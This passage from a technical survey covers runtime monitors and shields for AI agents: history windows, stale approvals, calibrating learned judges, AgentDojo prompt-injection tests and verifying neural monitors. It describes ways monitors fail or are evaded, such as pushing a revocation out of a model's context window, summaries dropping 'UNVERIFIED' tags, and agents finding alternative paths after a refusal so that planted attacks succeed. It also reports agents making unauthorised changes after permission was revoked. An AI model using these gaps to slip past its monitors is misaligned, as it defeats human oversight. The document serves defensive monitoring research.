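| Cooling-off rule | sufficient | "read, login" and "read, login, login", then send | sufficient if k is at least 2; for k = 1, "read, login" and "login, login", then send |

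A cautious monitor that sees too little of the history to apply a rule exactly in effect enforces a stricter one. If it sees past events only as an unordered set, the transfer rule becomes "at most one transfer ever", and the cooling-off rule becomes "no send after any read", which is Schneider's original example. Under the login rule, a customer's first session works normally, but once the set contains both a login and a logout, the monitor blocks every read.

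With a window, false blocks can be temporary or permanent. Under the login rule, a customer whose login has dropped out of the window can log in again, as after a session timeout. Under the revocation rule, a cautious monitor that has gone k events without a send will refuse all later sends, because the monitor cannot tell from any later event that a revoke never happened. It also refuses all transfers after the first k events of a run, since three earlier transfers may have dropped out of the window.

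How often does this matter? Suppose each event is a login or a logout with probability 0.02, independently of the others. A window of 100 events then contains neither with probability

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

The window therefore contains no session event to show whether the session is open about 13% of the time. An earlier read that the monitor allowed may still settle the question. If nothing does, a cautious monitor refuses the read and a permissive one allows it. A window of 228 events reduces the figure to 1%, and a window of 684 reduces it to one in a million. In practice, session events are not independent, and the window fails in long sessions, where one customer may work for hours after a single login.

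### Context windows, shortened logs and summaries

A language model that reads the end of a long log has this kind of window too, measured in tokens. If the window holds 100,000 tokens and each customer record takes up 5,000, twenty reads are enough to push a revoke out of view. An outsider who can make the assistant open long documents can push the revoke out deliberately.

A longer context window delays the problem. The flip-flop experiments addressed a separate matter, whether a model makes good use of what is still in its window. Once the revoke has left the window, training cannot recover it. The model's only sound option is to refuse, but if its instructions do not mention that events may be missing, it may infer from the absence of a revoke that none occurred, and so act as a permissive monitor.

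Some systems keep the beginning and end of a log and cut out the middle. This preserves the original instructions but can delete a revoke. If the system keeps the first m events and the last k, then "m logins, revoke, k reads" and "m logins, login, k reads" are both shortened to "m logins, k reads".

A summary can do much better, because its writer can choose what to keep. One sentence could record the few facts our five rules depend on, such as whether the session is open. But the writer has to know the rules in advance and update every item correctly. If the company adds the transfer rule halfway through a run, the monitor cannot get the number of earlier transfers from a summary that never mentioned them.

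A summary can also keep a claim but omit whether anyone verified it. *silence is endorsement* calls this "verification-status laundering". If a summary drops the tag from "the account holder has agreed to this transfer (UNVERIFIED)", the monitor gets the same text as it would if someone had checked the claim. A model may drop the tag by accident when it condenses a conversation, or someone earlier in the chain may present an unverified claim as settled.

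Clearing the monitor's memory has the same effect as cutting the log. A monitor that records attempted violations may stay in its "violation" state after it refuses a call, so engineers may want to reset it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) warns that a reset can also erase approvals and revocations that the monitor still needs. It recommends separating attempts from effects, so that refused calls stay in the audit log but do not count as completed. A language model cannot tell refused calls from completed ones if they look alike in the log it reads.

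### Events that the monitor cannot see or tell apart

A log can record everything the monitor observed and still miss events, such as a customer withdrawing permission by telephone. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) points out that standard monitors treat a proposition's absence from the trace as proof that it is false.

One example is a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste and must not return to base unless it has detected gamma radiation. If the trace records a return without gamma radiation, an ordinary monitor reports a violation. But if the radiation sensor was broken, radiation may have been present, and the return may have complied with the rule.

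Ferrando and Malvone replace each proposition with two, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false". If neither appears, the monitor has no information about that proposition. They also group propositions that the monitor cannot tell apart. In our example, if the log records both logins and logouts as "session changed", the login rule fails the view condition even if the monitor stores every entry. Their "rational" monitor can also change what it can observe. For our assistant, the monitor might similarly query the login server before deciding on a read.

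### Shields with incomplete observations

Caution is harder for a shield because it cannot always refuse an action. The water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows the effect of incomplete readings. With exact readings, the shield permits opening the valve at any level up to 93 litres.

Suppose the gauge shows only which ten-litre band the level is in. A shield that uses only the current reading must forbid opening the valve anywhere in the band from 90 to 99, although opening it at 92 would be safe. If the valve is already open and may close, the shield must close it as soon as the gauge shows this band.

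The shield can do better by storing the set of levels that fit all its observations so far. An open valve raises the level by at most 2 litres per second, so if the gauge has just moved up from the band below, the level is 90 or 91. The valve can safely stay open for another second as long as no possible level exceeds 97. The highest possible level is 91 now and rises to 93, 95 and 97 over the next three seconds, so the shield can leave the valve open for four more seconds before closing it.

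This method turns the original game into a game on sets of possible states. An output is safe only if it works for every state in the set and leads to a set from which the shield can continue safely. The number of sets can be exponential in the number of states, which makes the shield much harder to compute. Carr and colleagues studied shields under partial observation for reinforcement learning.

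Sometimes no safe strategy exists. Suppose the gauge fails completely when the level is 50 litres. Each second with the valve closed may lower the level by 1 litre, and each second with it open may raise the level by 2. The shield can keep the valve closed for at most 49 seconds in total before the tank might run dry, and open for at most 24 before it might overflow. After 73 seconds at the latest, neither setting is safe.

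### Agents that learn of events at different times

When several agents work together, the agent that has to decide may not see an event that has already happened. Bollig (2026) studies monitors for this situation in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*. An agent's causal past consists of its own earlier events and everything that has reached it through messages, directly or through other agents.

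In his example, one agent tests a change to a program, another checks its security, and a third decides whether to merge it. The tests pass, and the third agent receives the result. A later test fails, but the third agent decides before the message about the failure arrives, so its monitor allows the merge. A monitor with one central log, ordered by when messages were sent, would have blocked it.

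The rule "no merge after a failed test" fails the view condition at the third agent, because that agent's view is the same whether or not a failure message is on its way. Bollig's logic expresses a different rule, in which only visible failures count. In this logic, a condition can refer to the latest visible event of another agent and apply "since" to that agent's own history. It can also check that the test result is for the version now up for merging.

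Each agent counts how many events of every agent, including itself, are visible to it. It also stores the truth values of the relevant formulas at each agent's latest visible event. Each message carries a copy of this information, and the receiver replaces its own entries with any that are newer. Messages that arrive out of order therefore cannot overwrite newer information with older. Bollig proves that the verdict always matches the formula's meaning on the visible past, and he checked the core of the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

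The monitor's overhead is modest. In the code-review example, it took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test, increasing the number of agents from 2 to 32 raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes.

Writing these conditions correctly takes care. Bollig had a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra write a workflow in which a pass counts only if no failure has followed it. All three attempts ended with a correct condition, but one first applied "since" to the history of the wrong agent. The coding agent's own tests exposed the mistake.

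For an irreversible action, a rule that covers only the events a monitor can see may be too weak. Suppose one assistant receives a customer's revoke and another sends the messages. The second could check with the first before each send, but a revoke might arrive between the reply and the send. To close this gap, either the first assistant must delay processing any new revoke until the send is complete, or a single component must handle both revokes and sends.

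### Verdicts that go stale

Even a monitor with the complete history can act on outdated information if events continue while it decides. An automaton needs only a table lookup, so the software can check an event and carry it out in one uninterrupted step. A language model may take seconds. If a customer revokes permission for a message in that time, the message can still go out because the model approved it using the history from before the revocation.

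*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested agents on τ-bench tasks in which permission was revoked immediately before their first change to the data. Without protection, the agents based on Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the unauthorised change in all three of their runs, and the benchmark's scorer gave them full credit. When the system checked authorisation again at the moment of the change, no unauthorised change went through. In another condition, every agent that received notice of the revocation earlier in the task withheld the change, so the failures came from the timing of the information.

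In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured how quickly approvals expire in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a service that assigns jobs to servers. Their rules concern current measurements, such as the share of lost data packets, rather than the order of events. They recorded each proposed action and checked whether it would still be acceptable eight simulation steps later. To isolate the effect of time, they used an exact checker for the initial approval. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals had expired, depending on the system.

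They then added a test that estimates how long an approval will remain valid:

estimated lifetime = distance from the limit / recent average change per step

The method also caps the result. If packet loss is 6%, the limit is 10%, and loss has recently changed by about 1 percentage point per step, the approval lasts four steps. The system can no longer use an approval that is eight steps old, so it takes a fallback action. This test reduced the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%.

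Blocking more actions would also reduce that share, so the effect on reward matters. Shraga and colleagues examined this effect only in the sensor network. Their test left the average reward at −960, whereas rejecting every approval older than a fixed age lowered it to −1200. The method offers no guarantee, because a sudden change can exceed the recent average. It also needs a fallback that is itself safe.

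A separate test on the sensor network used four language models as judges. Depending on the model, between 11.5% and 36.8% of the approved actions were unacceptable eight steps later. These figures include actions that the model should have refused in the first place, so they do not show how much of the problem was due to delay.

For temporal rules, a designer can avoid estimating lifetimes. The monitor records how many events the history contained when the model read it. Just before the action takes effect, ordinary software checks the events added since then for a revoke, under the revocation rule, or a logout, under the login rule. If it finds one, it discards the approval and has the monitor decide again. No new event may take effect between this check and the action, or the approval could again be based on an outdated history.

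## What a monitor that sometimes errs can guarantee

Even with a complete and current history, a learned monitor can give a wrong verdict, and a single missed violation makes it unsound. Designers who use one must accept a weaker guarantee, such as at most a 1% chance that any violation takes effect during a run.

Two numbers describe how often a monitor errs. The miss rate β is the probability that it allows an event, given that the event violates the rule. The false-block rate α is the probability that it refuses an event, given that the event complies. Both rates depend on the events the monitor receives. A monitor that recognises a blunt request to email customer data may miss the same request phrased politely, so its miss rate depends on how common each phrasing is.

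### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

Many learned monitors score each proposed event higher the more likely it seems to violate the rule, and refuse the event if its score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Ray illustrates this with an artificial judge whose scores follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for compliant events and at 2.5 for violations, so we can calculate its error rates at any threshold.

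| Threshold | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 10% | 11% |
| 0.86 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.17 | 1% | 43% |
| −0.59 | 0.1% | 72% |

Plotting the false-block rate against the miss rate for every threshold gives the judge's trade-off curve, or ROC curve. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to find the best possible curve for given information. The best decision rule compares how probable the monitor's information would be if the event violated the safety rule with how probable it would be if the event complied. It blocks the event when the ratio exceeds a cutoff, and may decide at random when the ratio equals the cutoff. No other decision rule that uses the same information has a lower false-block rate at the same miss rate. This exact curve applies to a fixed stream, in which the monitor's decisions do not affect what the system proposes next.

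Extra information never makes the best rule worse, but a particular model may not use it well. Ray tested this on 123 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in tool outputs tries to hijack an agent. Each task gave two cases with the same tool call and the same instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one and from a tool's output, which has no authority to give instructions, in the other. The score was how often a model ranked the unauthorised call as riskier, with ties counted as half, so a model that ignored the source would score 50%. A model with 0.5 billion weights scored exactly 50%, one with 3 billion scored 56%, and one with 7 billion scored 97%.

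### How errors add up over a run

Suppose that the system attempts a violation at each step with probability q, and that the monitor misses an attempt with probability β. A violation then takes effect at a given step with probability qβ. If the steps are independent, all H steps pass without one with probability (1 − qβ)ᴴ, so

P(at least one violation) = 1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ

For q = 0.05, β = 0.01 and H = 1,000, this gives

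1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

A monitor that stops 99% of attempted violations therefore lets at least one through in 39% of runs. This share falls to 5% for runs of 100 steps and rises to 99% for runs of 10,000.

For the risk over 1,000 steps to fall to 1%, the monitor must miss no more than about one attempt in 5,000. The artificial judge could reach that rate only by refusing 85% of compliant events. Such a low rate is also hard to confirm, because an engineer would have to test the monitor on about 15,000 violations and find no misses to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 5,000.

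The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which often fails. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input will miss every identical copy of a message it has missed once. In an extreme case, the monitor might miss every violation in 1% of runs and none in the others. Its miss rate would still be 1%, but only about 1% of runs would contain a violation, with about 50 violations in each. The average would still be 0.5 violations per run, as with independent errors. However the errors are related, the union bound guarantees that the chance of at least one violation cannot exceed the average number of violations, here Hqβ = 0.5.

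Temporal rules also make violations dependent on one another, because one event can turn many later ones into violations. Suppose the revocation rule is in force and the assistant tries to send 50 messages after a customer revokes permission. If a language model judges each attempt from the history and has an independent 1% chance of missing each violation, the probability that at least one message goes out is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

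Now suppose the model only labels the customer's messages, and an automaton stores the "revoked" state. If the model misses a revoke with probability 1%, the risk of any violation falls to 1%, but after a miss all 50 messages go out. False revoke labels do more harm in this design, because a single one blocks all later sends. If the model mislabels one harmless message in a thousand as a revoke, the probability of at least one such error in 1,000 harmless messages is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. An engineer could have the assistant ask the customer to confirm each apparent revoke and hold back messages until the customer answers.

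A second judge may also help. Suppose that two judges each miss 1% of violations and the monitor refuses an event if either objects. If their misses are independent, both miss only one attempted violation in 10,000, and the risk over 1,000 steps falls from 39% to 0.5%. If they miss the same violations, the second judge doesn't help. Ray points out that the separate miss rates do not determine which case applies. The combined false-block rate ranges from the higher of the two judges' rates to their sum.

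### Choosing a threshold by conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses a sample of known violations to choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on misses. It works for any sample size and any distribution of scores. In Ray's version, the designer wants the chance of a violation in a run of H steps to be at most δ, and proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the permitted risk among the steps, which gives τ = δ/H.
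2. Collect n violating events, have the judge score them, and sort the scores.
3. Calculate k = (n + 1)τ, rounded down.
4. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold. If k is 0, refuse every event.

For a run of a single step, with δ = 0.05 and 99 known violations, k is 5. The monitor misses a new violation only if the violation's score is below the fifth smallest of the 99 known scores. The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that all orderings of the old scores and the new one are equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it falls among the lowest five with probability 5%.

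The same guarantee holds however good or bad the judge is. But a poor judge gives many violations low scores, so the threshold has to be set so low that it also blocks most compliant events.

For longer runs, the union bound adds up the risks of the steps, so errors within a run need not be independent, but this requires a much larger sample. With H = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, τ is 0.00005. If the designer has fewer than 19,999 examples of violations, k is 0 and the monitor refuses everything, which satisfies the guarantee but leaves the assistant unable to do anything. If the company knew that violations made up at most 5% of proposed events, the same proof would allow τ = 0.001, and 999 examples could be enough.

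The designer can avoid dividing by H by calibrating on whole runs. The designer takes the lowest score of any violating event in each recorded run, or infinity if there was none, and chooses the threshold from these values. With δ = 0.05, this can work with as few as 19 runs. But it requires the stronger assumption that whole new runs are exchangeable with whole recorded runs.

The guarantee is also only marginal, meaning it holds on average over all the samples the designer might have collected. In the example with 99 violations, about one sample in twenty gives a threshold with a true miss rate above 9%. The guarantee also averages over kinds of violation. If 4% of violations are messages hidden in calendar invitations, a monitor can miss all of them and still have an overall miss rate below 5%.

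Exchangeability may fail when the company installs a new version of the assistant or starts serving different customers. In general, calibration on benign data does not carry over to an adversary who chooses inputs to mislead the monitor.

### Predicting violations in physical systems

In an aircraft or a car, refusing the last command before a violation may be too late, so engineers use learned models to predict violations. They often write the rules in signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time limits to linear temporal logic. A typical rule is "the altitude stays at or above 750 metres for the next two seconds". The logic also defines a margin, which for this rule is the lowest altitude in those two seconds minus 750 metres. A positive margin means the aircraft complies.

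In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) calibrate such predictions. An LSTM predicts the altitude from the flight so far, and from this they compute a predicted margin. On each of k calibration flights, they subtract the actual margin from the predicted one, so a positive error means the prediction was too optimistic. They sort the errors in increasing order and take C to be the one in position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The monitor reports a new flight as safe only if its predicted margin exceeds C.

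With δ = 0.05, the prediction is too optimistic by more than C on at most 5% of flights, on average. Therefore, at most 5% of all flights violate the rule after the monitor reports them as safe. The violation rate among flights reported as safe can be higher than 5%. If the monitor reports only a tenth of all flights as safe, up to half of these could violate the rule.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter, using 5,680 flights for calibration and 100 for testing. The error was at most C on 96 of the test flights, and every test flight that the monitor reported as safe stayed above 750 metres. They also simulated a car under two different controllers, with 200 calibration runs for each. In one of 200 test runs, the monitor reported the run as safe but the car strayed too far from the centre of its lane.

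A second version of the method calibrates the prediction for each future moment separately, then assumes the worst case within the resulting limits. This identifies which part of the rule is at risk, but δ must be divided among all the moments. The F-16 test has 200 moments, so it needs at least 3,999 calibration flights, compared with 19 for the first version. With fewer than 3,999, C is infinite and the monitor never reports a flight as safe.

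Neural predictive monitoring trains a neural network to approximate a slower but more reliable program. In *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023) use a model checker, which determines whether the system could violate the rule within a time limit from its current state. The checker is usually too slow to run during operation, so they use it to label many states in advance and train the network on those labels. They treat states that the checker cannot decide as unsafe.

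Conformal prediction then turns the network's output into a set of verdicts that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set contains both "safe" and "unsafe", the prediction is unreliable, and the system can switch to a simple fail-safe controller. A monitor could satisfy the guarantee by always giving both verdicts, so designers look for the method that gives the smallest sets. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (2021) extends the approach to monitors that receive only a sequence of past measurements.

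These probabilities apply to states drawn from the distribution the designer chose. Cairoli and colleagues mention drawing states uniformly or according to how often the system visits them. If a network errs on 1% of uniformly drawn states and all of these lie close to an obstacle, it may err much more often on a robot that works near obstacles. The network also learns only one rule, so a new rule requires new labels and training. The LSTM in the F-16 test instead predicts the altitude itself, so engineers can use it for any rule about altitude.

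### Predicting violations from a learned Markov chain

ProbGuard, earlier called Pro2Guard, predicts violations by software agents as well as vehicles. Wang and colleagues first choose yes-or-no questions that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. They then count how often the robot moves from each state to each other state in recorded runs. In their example, the robot moved from "in the kitchen, stove off" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 cases, so they estimate the probability of that move as 17%.

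ProbGuard uses the resulting Markov chain to calculate the probability that the system will stay safe given its current state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. For rules with deadlines, it runs the chain alongside an automaton that counts down the remaining time, so the state of the rule does not depend on learning.

In driving-simulator tests, Wang and colleagues reported that the monitor gave a warning before every violation. With a threshold of 30%, warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, depending on the scenario, and there were no false alarms on safe runs. A warning 0.01 seconds ahead is useless because the monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to compute a prediction. At a threshold of 50%, the false-alarm rate was 75%. At 70%, warnings came up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run.

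They also tested household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Response | Minimum probability of staying safe | Unsafe outcomes | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
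| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent preserved far more of its usefulness than stopping it at the same threshold. But the agent may ignore a warning, so warnings are not enforcement in our sense.

Wang and colleagues also guarantee that, with enough recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence. They calculate that this requires between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving, and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household tasks. Their experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, so the guarantee does not apply to the results above.

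More data would not remove every source of error, because the method assumes that the future depends only on the current state. For example, an agent may be more likely to leave the stove on if it has just received a second request. If the chosen facts do not include requests, the chain gives the same prediction whether or not a second request has arrived, however many runs it learned from. The guarantee does not cover this kind of error.

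The monitor in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) builds a Markov chain from the current run alone and gives a verdict with a confidence score. The method assumes a finite number of states and a known minimum for the transition probabilities. The verdict is certain to become correct eventually, but a monitor that must decide on a payment now cannot wait for that.

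### When a refusal changes what happens next

ProbGuard's chain describes how the agent behaves without a monitor, but the agent may behave differently once the monitor starts to intervene. For example, an assistant that cannot send a message may give up, ask the customer or try another tool. Static tests of a judge don't capture such changes either, because they score a fixed list of events.

Ray proves that this can make it impossible to predict a monitor's performance from runs recorded without it. The proof compares two systems that each propose two events. The judge gives every event the same score, so its scores don't help. In both systems, the first event is a violation with some probability, say 5%, and if the monitor allows it, the second event always complies. The systems differ only after a refusal. In system A the second event still complies, but in system B the assistant looks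 for a way around the refusal, and the second event is a violation with probability 50%.

Suppose the monitor must prevent every violation. It has to refuse the first event in both systems, and 95% of these refusals are false blocks. In system A it can then allow the second event, for an average of 0.95 false blocks per run. In system B it must refuse the second event too, which raises the average to 1.45. Without a monitor, the two systems produce the same runs and the judge gives the same scores, so no analysis of those runs and scores can determine which average applies.

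If the designer knows how the system responds to refusals, and the model has finitely many states and steps, an algorithm can compute the best policy for the monitor. In one of Ray's examples, the first event gets a high or a low score. If the monitor refuses it, the system proposes a second event, which always gets the same score. The second event is a violation with probability 60% if the first score was high and 2% if it was low.

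With the risk per run limited to 5%, the best monitor that remembers the first score makes 0.55 false blocks per run on average. The best monitor without this memory averages 0.86, and one that must apply the same threshold to both events averages 1.14. It helps to keep refused events in the monitor's input because they can be evidence about what the system will attempt next, even though they never take effect.

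Nobody has an exact model of how a real language-model agent responds to refusals, so engineers have to run the agent with the monitor in place and measure the results.

### Static scores and live runs

Ray did both kinds of test with AgentDojo. In the static test, 23 judges scored the same 132 texts, of which 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were the goals of planted instructions. The judges ranged from small open models to commercial ones such as Claude Opus 4.5. For a randomly chosen request and planted goal, the probability that a judge scored the planted goal higher ranged from 66% to 86% across the judges. Larger models did not consistently do better.

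This test was hard because some planted goals look harmless when their source is unknown. It also contained no histories, so it did not measure whether the judges could apply a temporal rule.

Ray then calibrated each judge on half of the texts and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 500 different splits. With a permitted miss rate of 5%, every judge refused everything, because the method needs at least 19 violations to calibrate at that rate and half of the 35 available is only 17 or 18. With 10% permitted, Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion weights, missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of ordinary requests. With 20% permitted, its measured miss rate was 14%, but the sample was so small that the true rate could have been as high as 26%.

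In the live test, an agent based on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 carried out 949 tasks containing planted instructions. Ray repeated the tasks with two different judges deciding on each tool call before it ran.

| Judge | Successful attacks | Tool calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 of 949 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 30 of 949 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |
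| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 4 of 949 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks, but only by blocking most tool calls. In one group of 560 office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a judge, yet the smaller judge blocked 85% of the calls and reduced the share of completed tasks from 26% to 16%. The larger judge's effect on attacks could have been due to chance. The two judges used different thresholds, so the results do not show that smaller models make better monitors. A stronger agent would also complete more tasks and might respond to refusals differently.

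A further run of 389 tasks showed that refusals changed the agent's behaviour. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks that had succeeded without a monitor failed, but 5 attacks succeeded only with the monitor. With the larger judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Blocking a call sometimes led the agent to take a different path on which an attack succeeded.

Gemma 2 separated violations from ordinary requests fairly well in the static test, scoring 81%. But in live runs on two groups of tasks, none of the three thresholds Ray tried reduced successful attacks by more than chance could explain. On the banking tasks, the strictest threshold blocked 35% of tool calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144.

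## How a learned monitor can be checked or replaced by an automaton

Calibration and live tests estimate how often a learned monitor errs, but an explicit automaton comes with a proof of correctness. Researchers have tried to get such proofs for learned monitors. Some verify the trained network itself. Others use learning only to build an automaton, which they verify and run in place of a network. A designer can also keep a handwritten rule, learn a model of the watched system from data, and compute a shield from the two.

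### Searching a network for violations

In principle, a program could compare a recurrent network with the rule's automaton state by state. But a network that stores 100 numbers of 16 bits each can have up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states, far too many to list. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead learn a small automaton that imitates the network, and use the rule to direct the search for mistakes. Their procedure has four steps:

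1. Run the network on selected traces and build a candidate automaton that agrees with its verdicts. A standard method, Angluin's L* algorithm, selects the traces.
2. Check whether the candidate accepts any trace that the rule forbids. For two finite automata, an algorithm can settle this exactly.
3. If there is such a trace, run the network on it. If the network accepts it too, the search has found a real miss and stops. If the network rejects it, the candidate was wrong, so use the trace to correct the candidate and go back to step 1.
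4. If there is no such trace, run the network on random traces and look for one that it accepts but the candidate rejects. If one turns up, go back to step 1. Otherwise, report that the network satisfies the rule.

Suppose a network trained on the login rule ignores logouts. The candidate may then move to "open" at a login and stay there. Step 2 produces the trace "login, logout, read", and the network accepts it, which confirms that it misses this violation. A correct network would reject the trace, and the next candidate would include the move back to "closed". The engineer can look for false blocks by swapping accepted and rejected traces.

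Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested the method on 30 LSTMs. Each had learned to imitate a random automaton with at most 30 states and five kinds of event, with over 95% accuracy on its training data. The networks could have up to four layers of 600 units. They compared three methods for checking these networks against 138 rules in total, with a limit of ten minutes per check.

| Method | Average time | Average number of network runs | Checks that found a violation | Average length of violating trace |
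|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search directed by the rule | 21 s | 28,318 | 109 | 11 |
| Random testing | 92 s | 286,063 | 122 | 111 |
| Extract an automaton first, then check it | 444 s | 3,701,916 | 30 | 7 |

The directed search was the fastest, and its short traces make a fault easier to understand. But random testing found violations in 13 more checks, so the directed search missed a violation or ran out of time in at least 13 checks.

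An engineer can also use the candidate automaton to show that a mistake is systematic. If a violating trace passes through a loop in the candidate, the engineer can repeat the loop and test the longer traces. In one case, the network wrongly accepted the sequence "a, b, c, e" followed by another "e", and it made the same mistake when the first four events occurred up to 100 times in a row. The researchers found such families of traces with the same mistake for 81 of the 109 violations.

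They also trained seven networks to recognise possible chains of contact between people in places such as a hospital and a school. The networks averaged 99% accuracy on test data, but the directed search found a wrongly accepted chain of length 2 in every network, in 0.41 seconds on average. The valid chains in the training and test data had lengths from 5 to 15, so the accuracy figure did not cover chains this short.

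### Why a statistical bound is weaker than soundness

If step 4 finds no disagreement, the network is "probably approximately correct". This means that, with probability at least 1 − γ, a random trace has a probability below ε of being accepted by the network but forbidden by the rule.

We can calculate roughly how many random traces this takes. Suppose disagreements had a probability of at least ε. The chance that N independent traces would all fail to show one is then at most

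(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ e^(−εN)

Setting the right-hand side equal to γ gives N = ln(1/γ)/ε. Khmelnitsky and colleagues set both ε and γ to 0.0005, so N is about 15,200 traces. Their procedure uses somewhat more, because each return to step 4 adds another chance of passing a faulty network.

The result applies to the network, but only under the distribution the tester chose. Conformal calibration uses recorded violations, whereas this method generates artificial traces. By default, every kind of event is equally likely at each step, and a trace has a fixed probability of ending after each event.

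If that probability is 1%, traces average 99 events, and a trace reaches 760 events with probability 0.99⁷⁶⁰, or about 0.00048. A network that gave the wrong verdict on every trace of 760 events or more would still satisfy the bound.

Random testing can miss short traces too. With our seven kinds of event, a random trace begins with a given sequence of ten events less than once in 280 million times. If that sequence makes the network accept everything afterwards, the monitor is unsound, but 15,200 random traces will almost certainly not reveal it. An outsider who discovers the sequence can use it in every run.

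A practical objection to this kind of verification is that it needs an automaton for the rule, and that automaton could do the monitoring itself. A three-state table enforces the login rule exactly, so there is no reason to verify a large network for that rule alone. Verification makes more sense when the network classifies sessions by a broader criterion, such as whether they look fraudulent, and the login rule is only one requirement its verdicts must meet. Even then, the designer can enforce the login rule regardless of the network's output by running the table alongside the network and refusing any event that either rejects.

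### Proofs that cover every input

An invariant is a statement that holds at the start of a run and that every step preserves, so it holds throughout. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) uses invariants to verify networks without random sampling.

The running example stores one number, which starts at 0. At each step, the network adds an input between −3 and 3 and replaces a negative result with 0. The goal is to prove that the number stays below 16 for five steps. The invariant is that before step t, the number is at most 3(t − 1). This holds before step 1. If it holds before step t, the step adds at most 3, so the number is at most 3t before the next step. After five steps, the number is at most 15.

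For larger networks, a program proposes bounds of this form for each stored number. A verifier for networks without memory then checks that one step preserves the bounds and that the bounds imply the desired property. An earlier method copied the network for each step. On a small network run for 180 steps, the new method took 2.5 seconds, while the copying method had not finished after 24 hours.

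Jacoby and colleagues then tested six networks of about 220 neurons that identify a speaker by voice. They ran 2,850 checks, each testing whether small changes to the sound could make the second-ranked speaker overtake the first. The inputs lasted from 2 to 20 steps. The program proved that this could not happen in 67% of the checks, with a median time of 5.4 seconds and a maximum of 95 minutes. The other checks were inconclusive, because a proof could fail either when the network was vulnerable or when the bounds were too loose. The bounds widen with every step, so the program proved fewer properties for longer inputs.

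These proofs cover every input in the stated range, but only for small disturbances over a fixed number of steps. A proof for the login rule would need bounds that do not widen with each step. Suppose a network stores a number that should be at least 0.8 whenever the session is open and at most 0.2 whenever it is closed. If a verifier shows that each of the seven kinds of event keeps the number in the correct range, this holds for histories of every length. The only remaining task is to check the network's verdicts for numbers in those two ranges. If each send lowered the number by 0.001, the verifier's check of send events would fail, and a long enough series of sends might make the network treat an open session as closed.

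### Verifying transformer programs

Transformers are harder to verify, and no algorithm can do it for all of them. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, therefore verify programs in C-RASP, the counting language that researchers use to predict which tasks transformers can learn. The revocation rule takes two lines in such a program:

violation = send and (number of revokes so far ≥ 1)

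accept = (number of violations so far = 0)

Jiang and colleagues translate each count into a counter that updates with each event. This produces a program in Lustre, a language for embedded control software, which an existing tool called Kind 2 can analyse. Kind 2 tries to prove, for traces of every length, that one program accepts only traces that another accepts. If the claim is false, Kind 2 can return a trace that the first program accepts and the second rejects. No algorithm can settle every such question about C-RASP, so Kind 2 sometimes runs out of time.

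In one test, they searched for simpler versions of programs for 18 formal languages and used Kind 2 to try to prove that each new version was equivalent to the original. With a limit of 300 seconds, they succeeded for 15 languages, where verification took 10 to 91 seconds.

The proof applies only to the program, not to a trained transformer. Jiang and colleagues search for programs that fit labelled examples, and existing translations into C-RASP start only from idealised transformers. A company would have to run the program in place of the transformer to benefit from the proof.

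The version of C-RASP used here can also count events within a recent stretch, so it can express the cooling-off rule. It still cannot express the login and toggle rules. When Jiang and colleagues searched for a parity program anyway, the best one classified only 83% of its training examples correctly.

### Learning an automaton that comes with a proof

If the company deploys the same automaton that the engineer checked, the results of the check apply directly to the deployed monitor. An engineer can write the automaton for our five rules by hand. Learning one is useful when the rule concerns something the monitor cannot observe directly.

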